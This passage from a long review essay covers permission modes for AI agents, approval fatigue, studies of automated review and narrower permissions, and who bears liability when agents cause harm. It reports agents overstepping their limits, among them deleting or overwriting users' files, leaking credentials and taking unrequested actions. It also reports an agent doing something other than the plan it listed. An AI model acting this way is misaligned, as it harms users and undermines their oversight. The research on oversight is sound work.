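The solution is *a* = 21 and *b* = 1, so if the change of strategy explained the whole rise, people who approve automatically would have to interrupt about one turn in five and everyone else one in a hundred. The calculation treats all sessions as equally long, and the two sets of figures come from slightly different stages of use. But the predicted difference is so large that measuring interruption rates for each mode would quickly confirm it or rule it out.

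Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success on their hardest tasks doubled. They were presumably gaining experience too, which makes it harder to treat a rising interruption rate as a sign of an experienced supervisor. The two trends use different units, though, so they may be compatible.

Even if experienced users do monitor the agent, this would not show that they monitor riskier tasks more closely. Someone could give a harmless clean-up the same attention as a change to a live website.

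### Who reaches 750 sessions

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* gives the usual explanation, growing trust, but Anthropic counted sessions and did not measure trust. It also compared people at different stages of use, who may differ in other ways. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such people may have wanted full automation from their first week, while those who disliked the agent stopped using it and dropped out of the figures.

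The users and their work were also changing. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent operating software, which includes installing it on live systems, rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Some people may have loosened their settings because their tasks had changed, and others may have done so despite the change.

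The same analysis partly separates the effect of knowledge from that of use. It rated how well each person seemed to understand the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice's. A smaller difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. People who understand a task may therefore have good reason to let the agent do more of it. The analysis also found that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Risky actions, such as overwriting a shared file, are often decisions about how to do a task.

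### When the setting is not a choice

A setting shows what someone prefers only if they chose it. When Anthropic collected its February figures, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so the 80 per cent of beginners' sessions without full automatic approval include sessions by people who had never looked at the settings. Anthropic says that part of the later rise in full automatic approval may reflect users changing the settings to match preferences they already had.

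Departures from a default are more informative than agreement with it, because the user, or whoever set up the computer, must have acted to change the setting. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active users of the terminal version had written a standing rule to allow some commands. The figures don't show whether the bypassed sessions ran on isolated machines, as Anthropic recommends, or on laptops full of private files, so it is unclear whether those users were matching the setting to the risk.

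Since Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, manual sessions have revealed more about users' preferences than automatic ones, the reverse of the situation before. A user in auto mode may prefer it or may not have read the notice, whereas a user in manual mode is more likely to have chosen it. Suppose that 30 per cent of sessions ran automatically under the old default and 85 per cent did under the new one. If nobody changes modes just to defy the default, 30 per cent of sessions reflect a preference for automation, 15 per cent reflect a preference for manual approval, and the other 55 per cent follow the default. The 85 per cent figure alone would therefore greatly overstate the preference for automation.

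These shares are invented, but Anthropic could calculate real ones because it changed the default for some subscriptions before others. The comparison would be imperfect, since people on different plans may differ and some who had already chosen a mode got a prompt inviting them to switch. It would still be more informative than the share of sessions in each mode.

Sometimes users cannot express a preference. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents and found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, or to approve or refuse its actions. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting for each tool, but it sometimes treated the user's request as implied approval, and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Codex let users turn its automated reviewer on and off, but not for particular tools, so a user could not use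 this setting to have file searches reviewed automatically while approving emails herself.

At work, an employer may choose the autonomy setting. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a health company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, so their settings would reflect a single decision by the company. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) similarly argues that surveys mostly record what workers want AI to do, but once an organisation has deployed a system, its workers have to operate within whatever authority the system gives them.

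### A study that could settle it

A better study would give several hundred people an agent for their own work over about six months. At the start, each person would say which actions the agent should do alone, which it should ask about, and which it should never do. The researchers would then randomly give half of them an agent that asks by default and the other half one that acts without asking, and let everyone change the settings at any time. If people end up with the settings they want, the two groups' settings should be similar by the end, so a large remaining gap would mean that the default strongly influences which settings people use.

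Outside raters who could not see anyone's settings would score the agent's actions separately for severity, reversibility and visibility. Pochampally and colleagues suggest varying reversibility and visibility independently while keeping the stakes the same. For example, the agent might save a message as a draft, post it to a shared page where the user can delete it, or email it to a client. The researchers could use the approvals to calculate *G* for each person in the first and sixth months, and compare it with what that person had said she wanted. Following the same people, and including dropouts in the analysis, would show whether experience changes people's settings or only determines who remains.

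To test whether people who no longer approve actions are monitoring the agent or just letting it run out of habit, the study would have the agent occasionally begin something harmful, such as emailing a file to the wrong person. A hidden safeguard would keep anything from leaving the computer, and participants would have agreed to this without knowing when it would happen. People who are monitoring the agent should interrupt these attempts far more often than harmless actions of the same length, while people who have stopped paying attention should interrupt both at about the same rate.

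## What happens when people must approve each action

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 request approval while the agent works. The protection this gives depends on someone reading each prompt, understanding it and being ready to refuse. A single coding request, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of prompts, and people pay less attention as the prompts repeat, a problem researchers call approval fatigue.

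### Why people stop reading

People ignored permission requests long before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that few phone users noticed or understood the permissions an app asked for at installation, and that people readily accepted consent boxes similar to ones they had seen before. But the design of a warning made a large difference, so repetition does not make every warning useless.

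Habituation partly explains why people approve requests without reading them carefully. After seeing only harmless prompts, people come to expect the next one to be harmless too, and clicking "allow" becomes routine. Time pressure also contributes. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using a faster tool. Another called reading every request exhausting. In their survey, 47.7 per cent of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default.

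In the same survey, 76.6 per cent said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to save effort if the prompt shows which requests are serious, but a prompt usually shows a command, which may reveal little about what will happen to the user's files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the result. One option was to stop asking about that editing command, which would have approved many future edits in advance. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, and the prompt does not display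 the contents, so reading it more carefully would not help.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to cause it, and 83 pointed out a flaw that had not yet caused harm. Agents overwrote or deleted people's work and leaked their passwords and access keys. Among cases where it was clear whether the user could recover, 40 per cent involved a permanent loss, total or partial.

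Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not tell the user enough to decide. A few reports involved both. Review was seldom the only cause. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the agent software contributed to 218.

These figures show how approval fails but not how often, because people post about folders they lost and have little reason to post about deletions they refused. The 80 cases of automatic approval also are not evidence of how well people read prompts, because no prompts appeared. Zhong and colleagues attribute those cases to the hundreds of prompts a session can otherwise bring. That is plausible, but some people may have just wanted to leave the agent running.

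### Anthropic's tests

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it published its own evidence against manual approval. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reviewing them.

An approval rate alone cannot show whether people are reviewing commands carefully. If 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, someone who reads everything and refuses exactly those 10 has an approval rate of 99 per cent, and so does someone who refuses 10 at random. Comparing approval rates for commands and plans is more informative, but people often reject a plan because they want a different design, which is a different judgement from spotting a dangerous command.

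In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor worked in a test environment on what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

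Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to agree would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, and testers would have had to answer all those prompts.

Refusals of the dangerous command fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers. Even at the start, more than four in five people approved the command, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the problem.

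Anthropic used these results to justify a product change, and the experiment favours its case because the testers had nothing of their own at stake. Their task was to finish somebody else's project in an environment set up for the study. A developer whose only copy of a database is on the machine has much more reason to read each command before approving it. The results also cover only clearly dangerous commands. An earlier version of auto mode had missed 17 per cent of real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

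Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions from May and June that its safety system flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample includes only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

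The alternative to automated review is often no review, rather than manual approval. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks bypassed, and 62 per cent of users had at some time bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For someone who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, an automated reviewer that misses one dangerous command in nine is a large improvement.

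### A day with a simulated assistant

In August 2026, Yan tested approval with 113 people from outside the software industry, who each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were needed for the user's request. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass, posting publicly about the trip or reading private messages. In one group, every action needed the user's approval. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of the four categories in Yan's prototype, such as spending money.

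| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules participants later than everyone else, but the result was similar without them.

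The rules were weak because people mostly chose not to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four. Even for private information, where every action in the simulation was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful, 23 people chose "ask". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

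It is less clear why people with standing rules approved more than the others when they saw the same prompts. Some of the difference comes from selection, since those who had chosen "never" did not see a prompt. But selection cannot explain all of it, because the group let through about 60 per cent of all its overreach actions, with or without a prompt, compared with 40 per cent for people who approved each action. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already taken care of safety. Yan's study cannot test this explanation, though it did find that people in all three groups felt about equally in control.

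People who chose "ask" also did not always stick to their earlier views. Before the simulated day, they had said what they would want the assistant to do in several situations. In 56 cases, someone was later prompted to approve an action to which they had said "never", and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Some of them may have reconsidered for good reasons. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never", because it postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes.

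### Why the two results differ

In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, far fewer than the automated reviewer did. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action stopped six in ten overreach actions, slightly more than the group with automated review did.

Much of the contrast comes from what the automated reviewer was allowed to do. Anthropic's could block a command by itself, while Yan's could only allow an action or pass it to the user. Yan's reviewer passed all seven overreach actions to the user, so people made the final decision on each of them in both groups. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the user wanted: moving a promotional email to the trash, booking a ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate file. In both studies, a model was better at recognising unwanted actions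 than people were at refusing them, though Yan's reviewer was tested on only 18 scripted actions.

Differences between the studies may explain why Yan's participants refused so much more often than Anthropic's testers. The prompts in Yan's study were easier to judge because they described each action in plain words with the amount or recipient. Seven of the 18 actions were unwanted, so refusing was ordinary, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among otherwise routine prompts. Yan's participants also had only 18 decisions to make and spent about eight seconds on each.

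The two studies also measured different mistakes. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 were glad to have the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but approving it was hardly careless. Approving a destructive command is harder to defend, except in a test environment where it can do no harm.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Fatigue is unlikely to be the main factor, since Anthropic's testers did badly from the start. Yan's results suggest that plain descriptions and fewer routine prompts would help, but her participants still let through 40 per cent of the actions they had not requested and, like Anthropic's testers, had nothing real at stake.

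### Approving a plan

A plan gives the user one decision to make before the work starts, when changing course is still easy, and describes it in words she can understand. The 39 per cent rejection rate shows that people engage with plans. Many developers want to be consulted at this level. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

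But a plan describes what the agent intends, and the agent may do something else. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents for *When Should Users Check?* and found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. In one case, the agent listed selecting 4 July for a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Approving a plan to travel on the 4th would not have caught this. Plans also seldom list the commands the agent will use, so approving "clean up the old test files" does not specify which files it will delete.

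### Checking at chosen points

Checking the work partway through can catch a step that has gone wrong. Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of when to check as a problem of saving time. They observed that a person confirms the result, looks back for the error if something is wrong, corrects it, and waits while the agent redoes the work from there. Frequent checks take time, but with fewer checks there are more steps to search and redo after an error.

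For a stretch of steps from *i* + 1 to *j*, with a check at the end, the expected time is

check + Σ P(first error at step *m*) · (search from *i* + 1 to *m* + correction + redo from *m* to *j*)

plus the expected time for the rest of the task. The probability that the first error comes at step *m* is the chance that every earlier step since the last check was right, multiplied by the chance that step *m* is wrong. Zhou and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, comparing every possible position for the next check.

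Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. A check takes the user 20 seconds, looking back takes 10 seconds a step, and redoing work takes 30 seconds a step. Correction takes the same time whenever the user finds the error, so the comparison can leave it out. If the redone steps are always right, the expected times are:

| When the user checks | Expected time |
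|---|---|
| After every step | 240 seconds |
| After every two steps | 158 seconds |
| After every five steps | 142 seconds |
| Only at the end | 174 seconds |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why both extremes can be wasteful. The best schedule also changes as agents improve. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, one check at the end takes about 41 seconds on average, while two checks take about 52.

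In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with checks at points set by the model and once with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine people (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks took 13.54 per cent less time with them. The experiment shows that intermediate checks are better than a single final check, but it did not test approval of every step, so there is only the model to suggest that they are also better than constant prompts.

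Checkpoints also cannot replace every prompt. The calculation treats an error as lost time because it assumes the agent can redo the work. If step three deletes a mailbox or pays the wrong person, a check after step five comes too late. The agent would need a fixed rule to ask before such actions, and could use checkpoints for the rest.

### Permissions with a narrower scope

An "Always allow" button ends the repeated prompts, but it usually grants a very broad permission. Wang and colleagues point out that each click widens what the agent may do, and that the systems they reviewed had no principled way to narrow it again. People click the button as much to stop the prompts as because they trust the agent. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), asked before the study began, only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always allow"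 just to make prompts go away.

The program ConLeash makes clicking "Always allow" less dangerous. If an agent wants to search a sales folder for prices, an ordinary "Always allow" would cover that search tool everywhere. ConLeash offers to allow searches only in the file being searched, or only in that folder. It records what the user has approved the agent to read, where the output may go, how sensitive the data is, and what effect the action has. A later request runs without a prompt if it stays within all four limits. If the agent tries to search the whole home folder, ConLeash asks again.

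Participants chose "Always allow" in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3 per cent with ordinary prompts, and 41.9 per cent of the agent's requests ran without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. They could also write bans in their own words, such as never sending a tax form to anyone. ConLeash turned 45 of their 48 bans into working rules and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

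This is encouraging compared with Yan's result, where people avoided deciding anything in advance. The ConLeash participants made their choices with a particular file or folder in front of them, while Yan's had to give one answer for every purchase or deletion the assistant might propose. But the ConLeash study was small, and the researchers who built the program supplied the tasks. The reported results cover which permissions people granted and how they liked the program, and not whether they refused when ConLeash asked again about something harmful. Someone who habitually clicks through prompts could click through that one too, and could always choose the widest scope on offer.

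ConLeash asks for approval again in cases that an automated reviewer is likely to miss. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and counted 291 requests that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, and Claude Code's auto mode caught 6. They note that auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, while most of the 291 requests were for ordinary actions in a new place, such as deleting a folder in a different project. ConLeash prompted between five and six times a session, out of about 29 requests, so the extra interruptions seem bearable.

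### Learning from past decisions

Hedwig, a coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, is designed to spare the user from setting permissions. It scores each action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions. In their demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but were listed for the user to inspect afterwards, and those below 0.20 needed approval. Every decision adjusts the features' weights. Rules the user has stated, such as never writing to a certain folder, apply whatever the score, and the user can withdraw Hedwig's accumulated trust on one topic without resetting the rest.

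The evidence so far comes from invented users. Shukla and colleagues trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions by a cautious developer, repeated three times, and had it make 11 changes to a program. It asked about all four changes that a separate model judged the developer would want to see, and about two others. Claude Code, with the developer's wishes written in an instruction file, asked about two of the four. For a permissive developer, who should have been asked nothing, Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code asked none. The comparison was run only once, and Claude Code started without any history.

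A more serious objection is that people may approve requests because they are tired. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, and Hedwig illustrates the danger. When a user has approved at least 90 per cent of past requests, Hedwig classes her as preferring fewer check-ins and skips its check on low-risk plans. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of prompts. If Hedwig learned from their records, it would class the average user as wanting less oversight, even if she had stopped reading the prompts. It would then ask her less often, giving her fewer chances to refuse a request and correct that classification.

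A system can weaken this loop by giving refusals and edits more weight than quick approvals, since they take effort and are therefore better evidence of what someone wants. Hedwig already records how carefully a developer reviews changes. Yan suggests that a system should use a pattern of approvals to propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient, and let the user confirm it. The user would then make one deliberate decision, which is safer than having the system infer a preference from many hurried approvals.

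### Replacing approval with undo

Zhong and colleagues would remove most approvals for file changes. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it, and the user reviews the combined result once, at the end. YoloFS still requires the user's approval before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password, because reading it can't be undone.

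In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, and YoloFS left them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. The final review shows which files changed, so the user doesn't have to judge commands that are hard to read. A user in a hurry could still accept a long list of changes without reading it, but would have to review changes only once per session instead of dozens of times. YoloFS also cannot undo effects outside the computer, such as an email that has already been sent.

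## Who is responsible when the user chose the setting

When an agent causes irreversible harm, someone bears the loss, and the company behind the agent can point out that the user chose the mode in which it happened.

### How a setting becomes a defence

Suppose an email agent has a mode called "Send without asking". A user switches it on before a holiday, and the agent promises a client a discount that loses her £5,000. When she complains, the company replies that the mode's name made the risk plain, that she accepted terms making her responsible for whatever the agent sends, and that it has a record of when she switched the mode on.

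Some products already have modes whose names describe the freedom they give the system, such as "Skip all approvals" in Anthropic's browser agent and "Full access" in OpenAI's Codex. Someone who loses her own files in Claude Code's bypass mode has also ignored Anthropic's advice to use it only on an isolated machine. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) notes that manufacturers of partly automated cars also use their terms to make the driver liable, by requiring her to stay alert and take over at any moment.

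A record of which mode was active doesn't show whether the user read the warning and accepted the risk. She may have kept a default or followed her employer's settings, neither of which involves much choice.

### The case for holding users to their choice

Adults routinely take risks with their own property, and most people would resent a company that stopped them. The user also knows things the company cannot, such as which folder holds scrap work, whether she has a backup, and how a particular client would react to a clumsy email. She is often the best judge of how much freedom the system can safely have, and she benefits from the time saved.

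If the company had to cover every loss in its least restricted mode, it would probably withdraw the mode or charge more for it. People who run agents carefully on isolated machines would then lose the mode or pay more because of those who don't.

This argument is strongest when the person who chose the setting is also the one harmed, and when the mode's description would lead her to expect that kind of accident. A programmer who selects "Full access" on a computer without backups and loses a folder roughly fits this case. The argument fails when the agent harms someone else, such as a client whose prices it sends to another client, because that person never agreed to the setting.

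### Knowledge and control

People usually hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person could roughly foresee it and do something about it. Choosing a mode gives a user less foresight and control than it seems to.

A user chooses the setting before the agent has done anything, and her choice covers weeks of actions that she could not list. She may not know what restrains the agent. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that act on their own schedule, found that users could not tell from talking to a companion whether its restraint was built into the code, depended on the model, or was missing by default. The study also describes a participant who had set her companion's wake-up time but saw what it did next as its own decision. The developer's prompts and defaults, which she could not see, had also shaped that decision.

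Users have even less control once the agent is running. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures, includes cases where the user regains control only after a consequential action has begun, or where the agent continues after the user tries to stop it. Approval prompts come early enough for the user to prevent an action, but people often approve them without paying much attention.

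In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases was the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected. An agent's user can end up in the same position, formally in charge of every action but able to control few of them in practice.

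The nearest person sometimes does deserve the blame, and Elish's term does not identify those cases. One way to find them is to ask whether a reasonably careful person with the same information and time would have prevented the harm. By this test, someone who approves a prompt to delete a clearly named client folder would deserve blame, but someone who approves a routine setup script would not if the prompt doesn't display the script's contents.

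The law professor Daniel Solove made a related argument about privacy in 2013. Much privacy law relies on what he called privacy self-management, in which companies disclose what they do with personal data and each person decides whether to consent. Solove argued that even careful, well-informed people cannot do this well, because too many companies hold their data and harm often comes from combining pieces that seemed harmless separately.

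Agent settings have only part of this problem. Most people use a few agents, not hundreds, and a missing folder is easier to notice than a profile built from years of purchases. But permissions do combine, so a user may sensibly let an agent read the payroll and, a month later, let it email colleagues, without deciding that it may send them the payroll data.

The harder objection to Solove is that if people do not choose, somebody else must choose for them. He accepted this and acknowledged that rules overriding consent also prevent bargains people want. With agents, though, a law could let users choose the mode without treating that choice as agreement to pay for every failure.

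### How people divide the blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described hypothetical crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some crashes, the main driver was steering safely until the backup swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup, and whether the backup was a person or a machine made no significant difference.

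In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both were at fault. Participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in one experiment and 13 in another. When the main driver was a machine, it received an average rating of 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it made the same mistake in both cases. The effect disappeared in a third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

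When an agent proposes a harmful command and the user approves it, the case resembles the stories in which both drivers failed. If the result carries over, the user's presence would reduce the blame on the agent and its maker, even if she approved the command by reflex.

Beckers and colleagues tested whether people blame a driver less when the driver could not have reacted in time. They gave each of 250 people one of five stories in which a car had driven itself well for a long time, suddenly asked the driver to take over, and crashed when the driver failed to do so. The driver was alert, briefly distracted or distracted for longer, and the distraction was either the entertainment system or a wandering mind. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash but blamed them no less. They rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver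 on a 100-point scale.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports two studies in which participants blamed machine drivers slightly more than human drivers for mistakes. This may be compatible with Awad and colleagues' results, because their machines also received the most blame when no person shared the driving.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to varying the autonomy level itself. Participants read stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts after dealing with a user, with the user deciding more in some stories than in others. They rated the blame for the AI and the user on separate scales from 0 to 100.

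| What the user decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The goal (making money) and the method (hacking) | 87 | 47 |
| Only the goal | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the method, and letting the AI choose the goal as well made no further difference. In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants then judged the user less harshly, but their judgement of the AI barely changed.

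These results seem to conflict with the car studies, where people blamed the human despite the automation. A likely reason is that people expect a driver to watch the road, whereas the user in the bank story had only asked for something harmless. If so, a user who approves each action would look more like the driver, and one who hands over a goal in an automatic mode would look more like the bank user. Users could then get more blame in an approval mode than in an automatic one, even if they read few of the prompts.

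None of these experiments varies who chose the level of autonomy. A direct test would describe one accident and vary only whether the user, her employer or the manufacturer had chosen the level.

### Where the machine's share goes

A court cannot order an AI system to pay, so any blame people put on it has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in two of four invented cases. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that the AI could not legally bear fault.

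About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three of them began with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, but two of them then revised it very differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| The other juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

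The first of these jurors moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The other gave the company less blame than before, although it had deployed the AI. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user. Some of that is rescaling, since the remaining shares have to rise when one party drops out. But in 26 of 95 judgements, the victim or the user received more blame than proportional rescaling would have given them.

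The jurors worked alone online and all had university degrees, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. Nguyen and colleagues also note an argument for a simpler rule. An employer is generally liable for an employee's share of the fault, and the law could treat a company's AI the same way.

### What the choice is worth in court

American juries often divide fault in percentages, and state law determines how the victim's own share affects the payment. Suppose an agent does $100,000 of damage to the person using it, and the jury decides that her choice of mode was partly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues describe the rules behind these figures:

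| Her share of the fault | The award shrinks by her share | She gets nothing from 50% | She gets nothing for any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 | $99,000 | $0 |
| 49% | $51,000 | $51,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |

Where the 50 per cent rule applies, a jury that finds a warning slightly clearer could cost her $51,000.

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026. The rule applies to users as well as companies, so a user whose agent deletes a colleague's work can't use that defense. But defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and,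 as the bill-summary site PolicyRisk explains, present evidence that other people were at fault. A company can therefore still argue that the user chose the wrong mode.

Colorado passed a narrower law in 2026. From January 2027, in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions, courts there will divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed.

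The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including AI and other software, whether or not the manufacturer was careless (Inside Privacy). It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Baird (2026) reported in September that three member states had written it into national law and twelve more had drafts.

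Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer cannot use contract terms to limit this liability towards an injured person, so accepting the terms of service does not remove her claim. Her choice of mode could still matter, because courts judge whether a product is defective partly by how its maker presented it, including labels and instructions, and can reduce her compensation if she was also at fault. The directive also does not cover data used for professional purposes, so it excludes many of the losses that coding agents cause.

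The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties that regulators enforce, but it does not determine who compensates whom. Under the Act, a provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it for work. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, while the deployer has to follow the instructions and assign competent people to the oversight. A provider could not meet its duty just by telling the deployer to be careful. This division of duties would seldom help the user of an ordinary email or coding agent, because those uses are generally not high-risk, and someone who runs an agent for private purposes is not a deployer.

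### The Tesla verdict

A federal jury in Florida weighed a driver's use of automation against the maker's design. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

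McGee settled with the plaintiffs, according to CBT News. Tesla went to trial, arguing that he alone was at fault and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted in Carscoops). In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Claims Journal, 2026) puts compensation for Angulo and for Benavides' estate at $42.6 million and punitive damages at $200 million, more than four fifths of the total.

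In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups support Tesla, so the verdict may not survive.

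The plaintiffs' argument about the name "Autopilot" also matters for agents. If the name led a driver to expect too much, it increases the maker's responsibility, and a blunt name such as "Skip all approvals" might reduce it. But Benavides and Angulo had not chosen any setting, and the verdict does not show how a jury would treat a driver who sued over his own injuries.

### The Replit deletion

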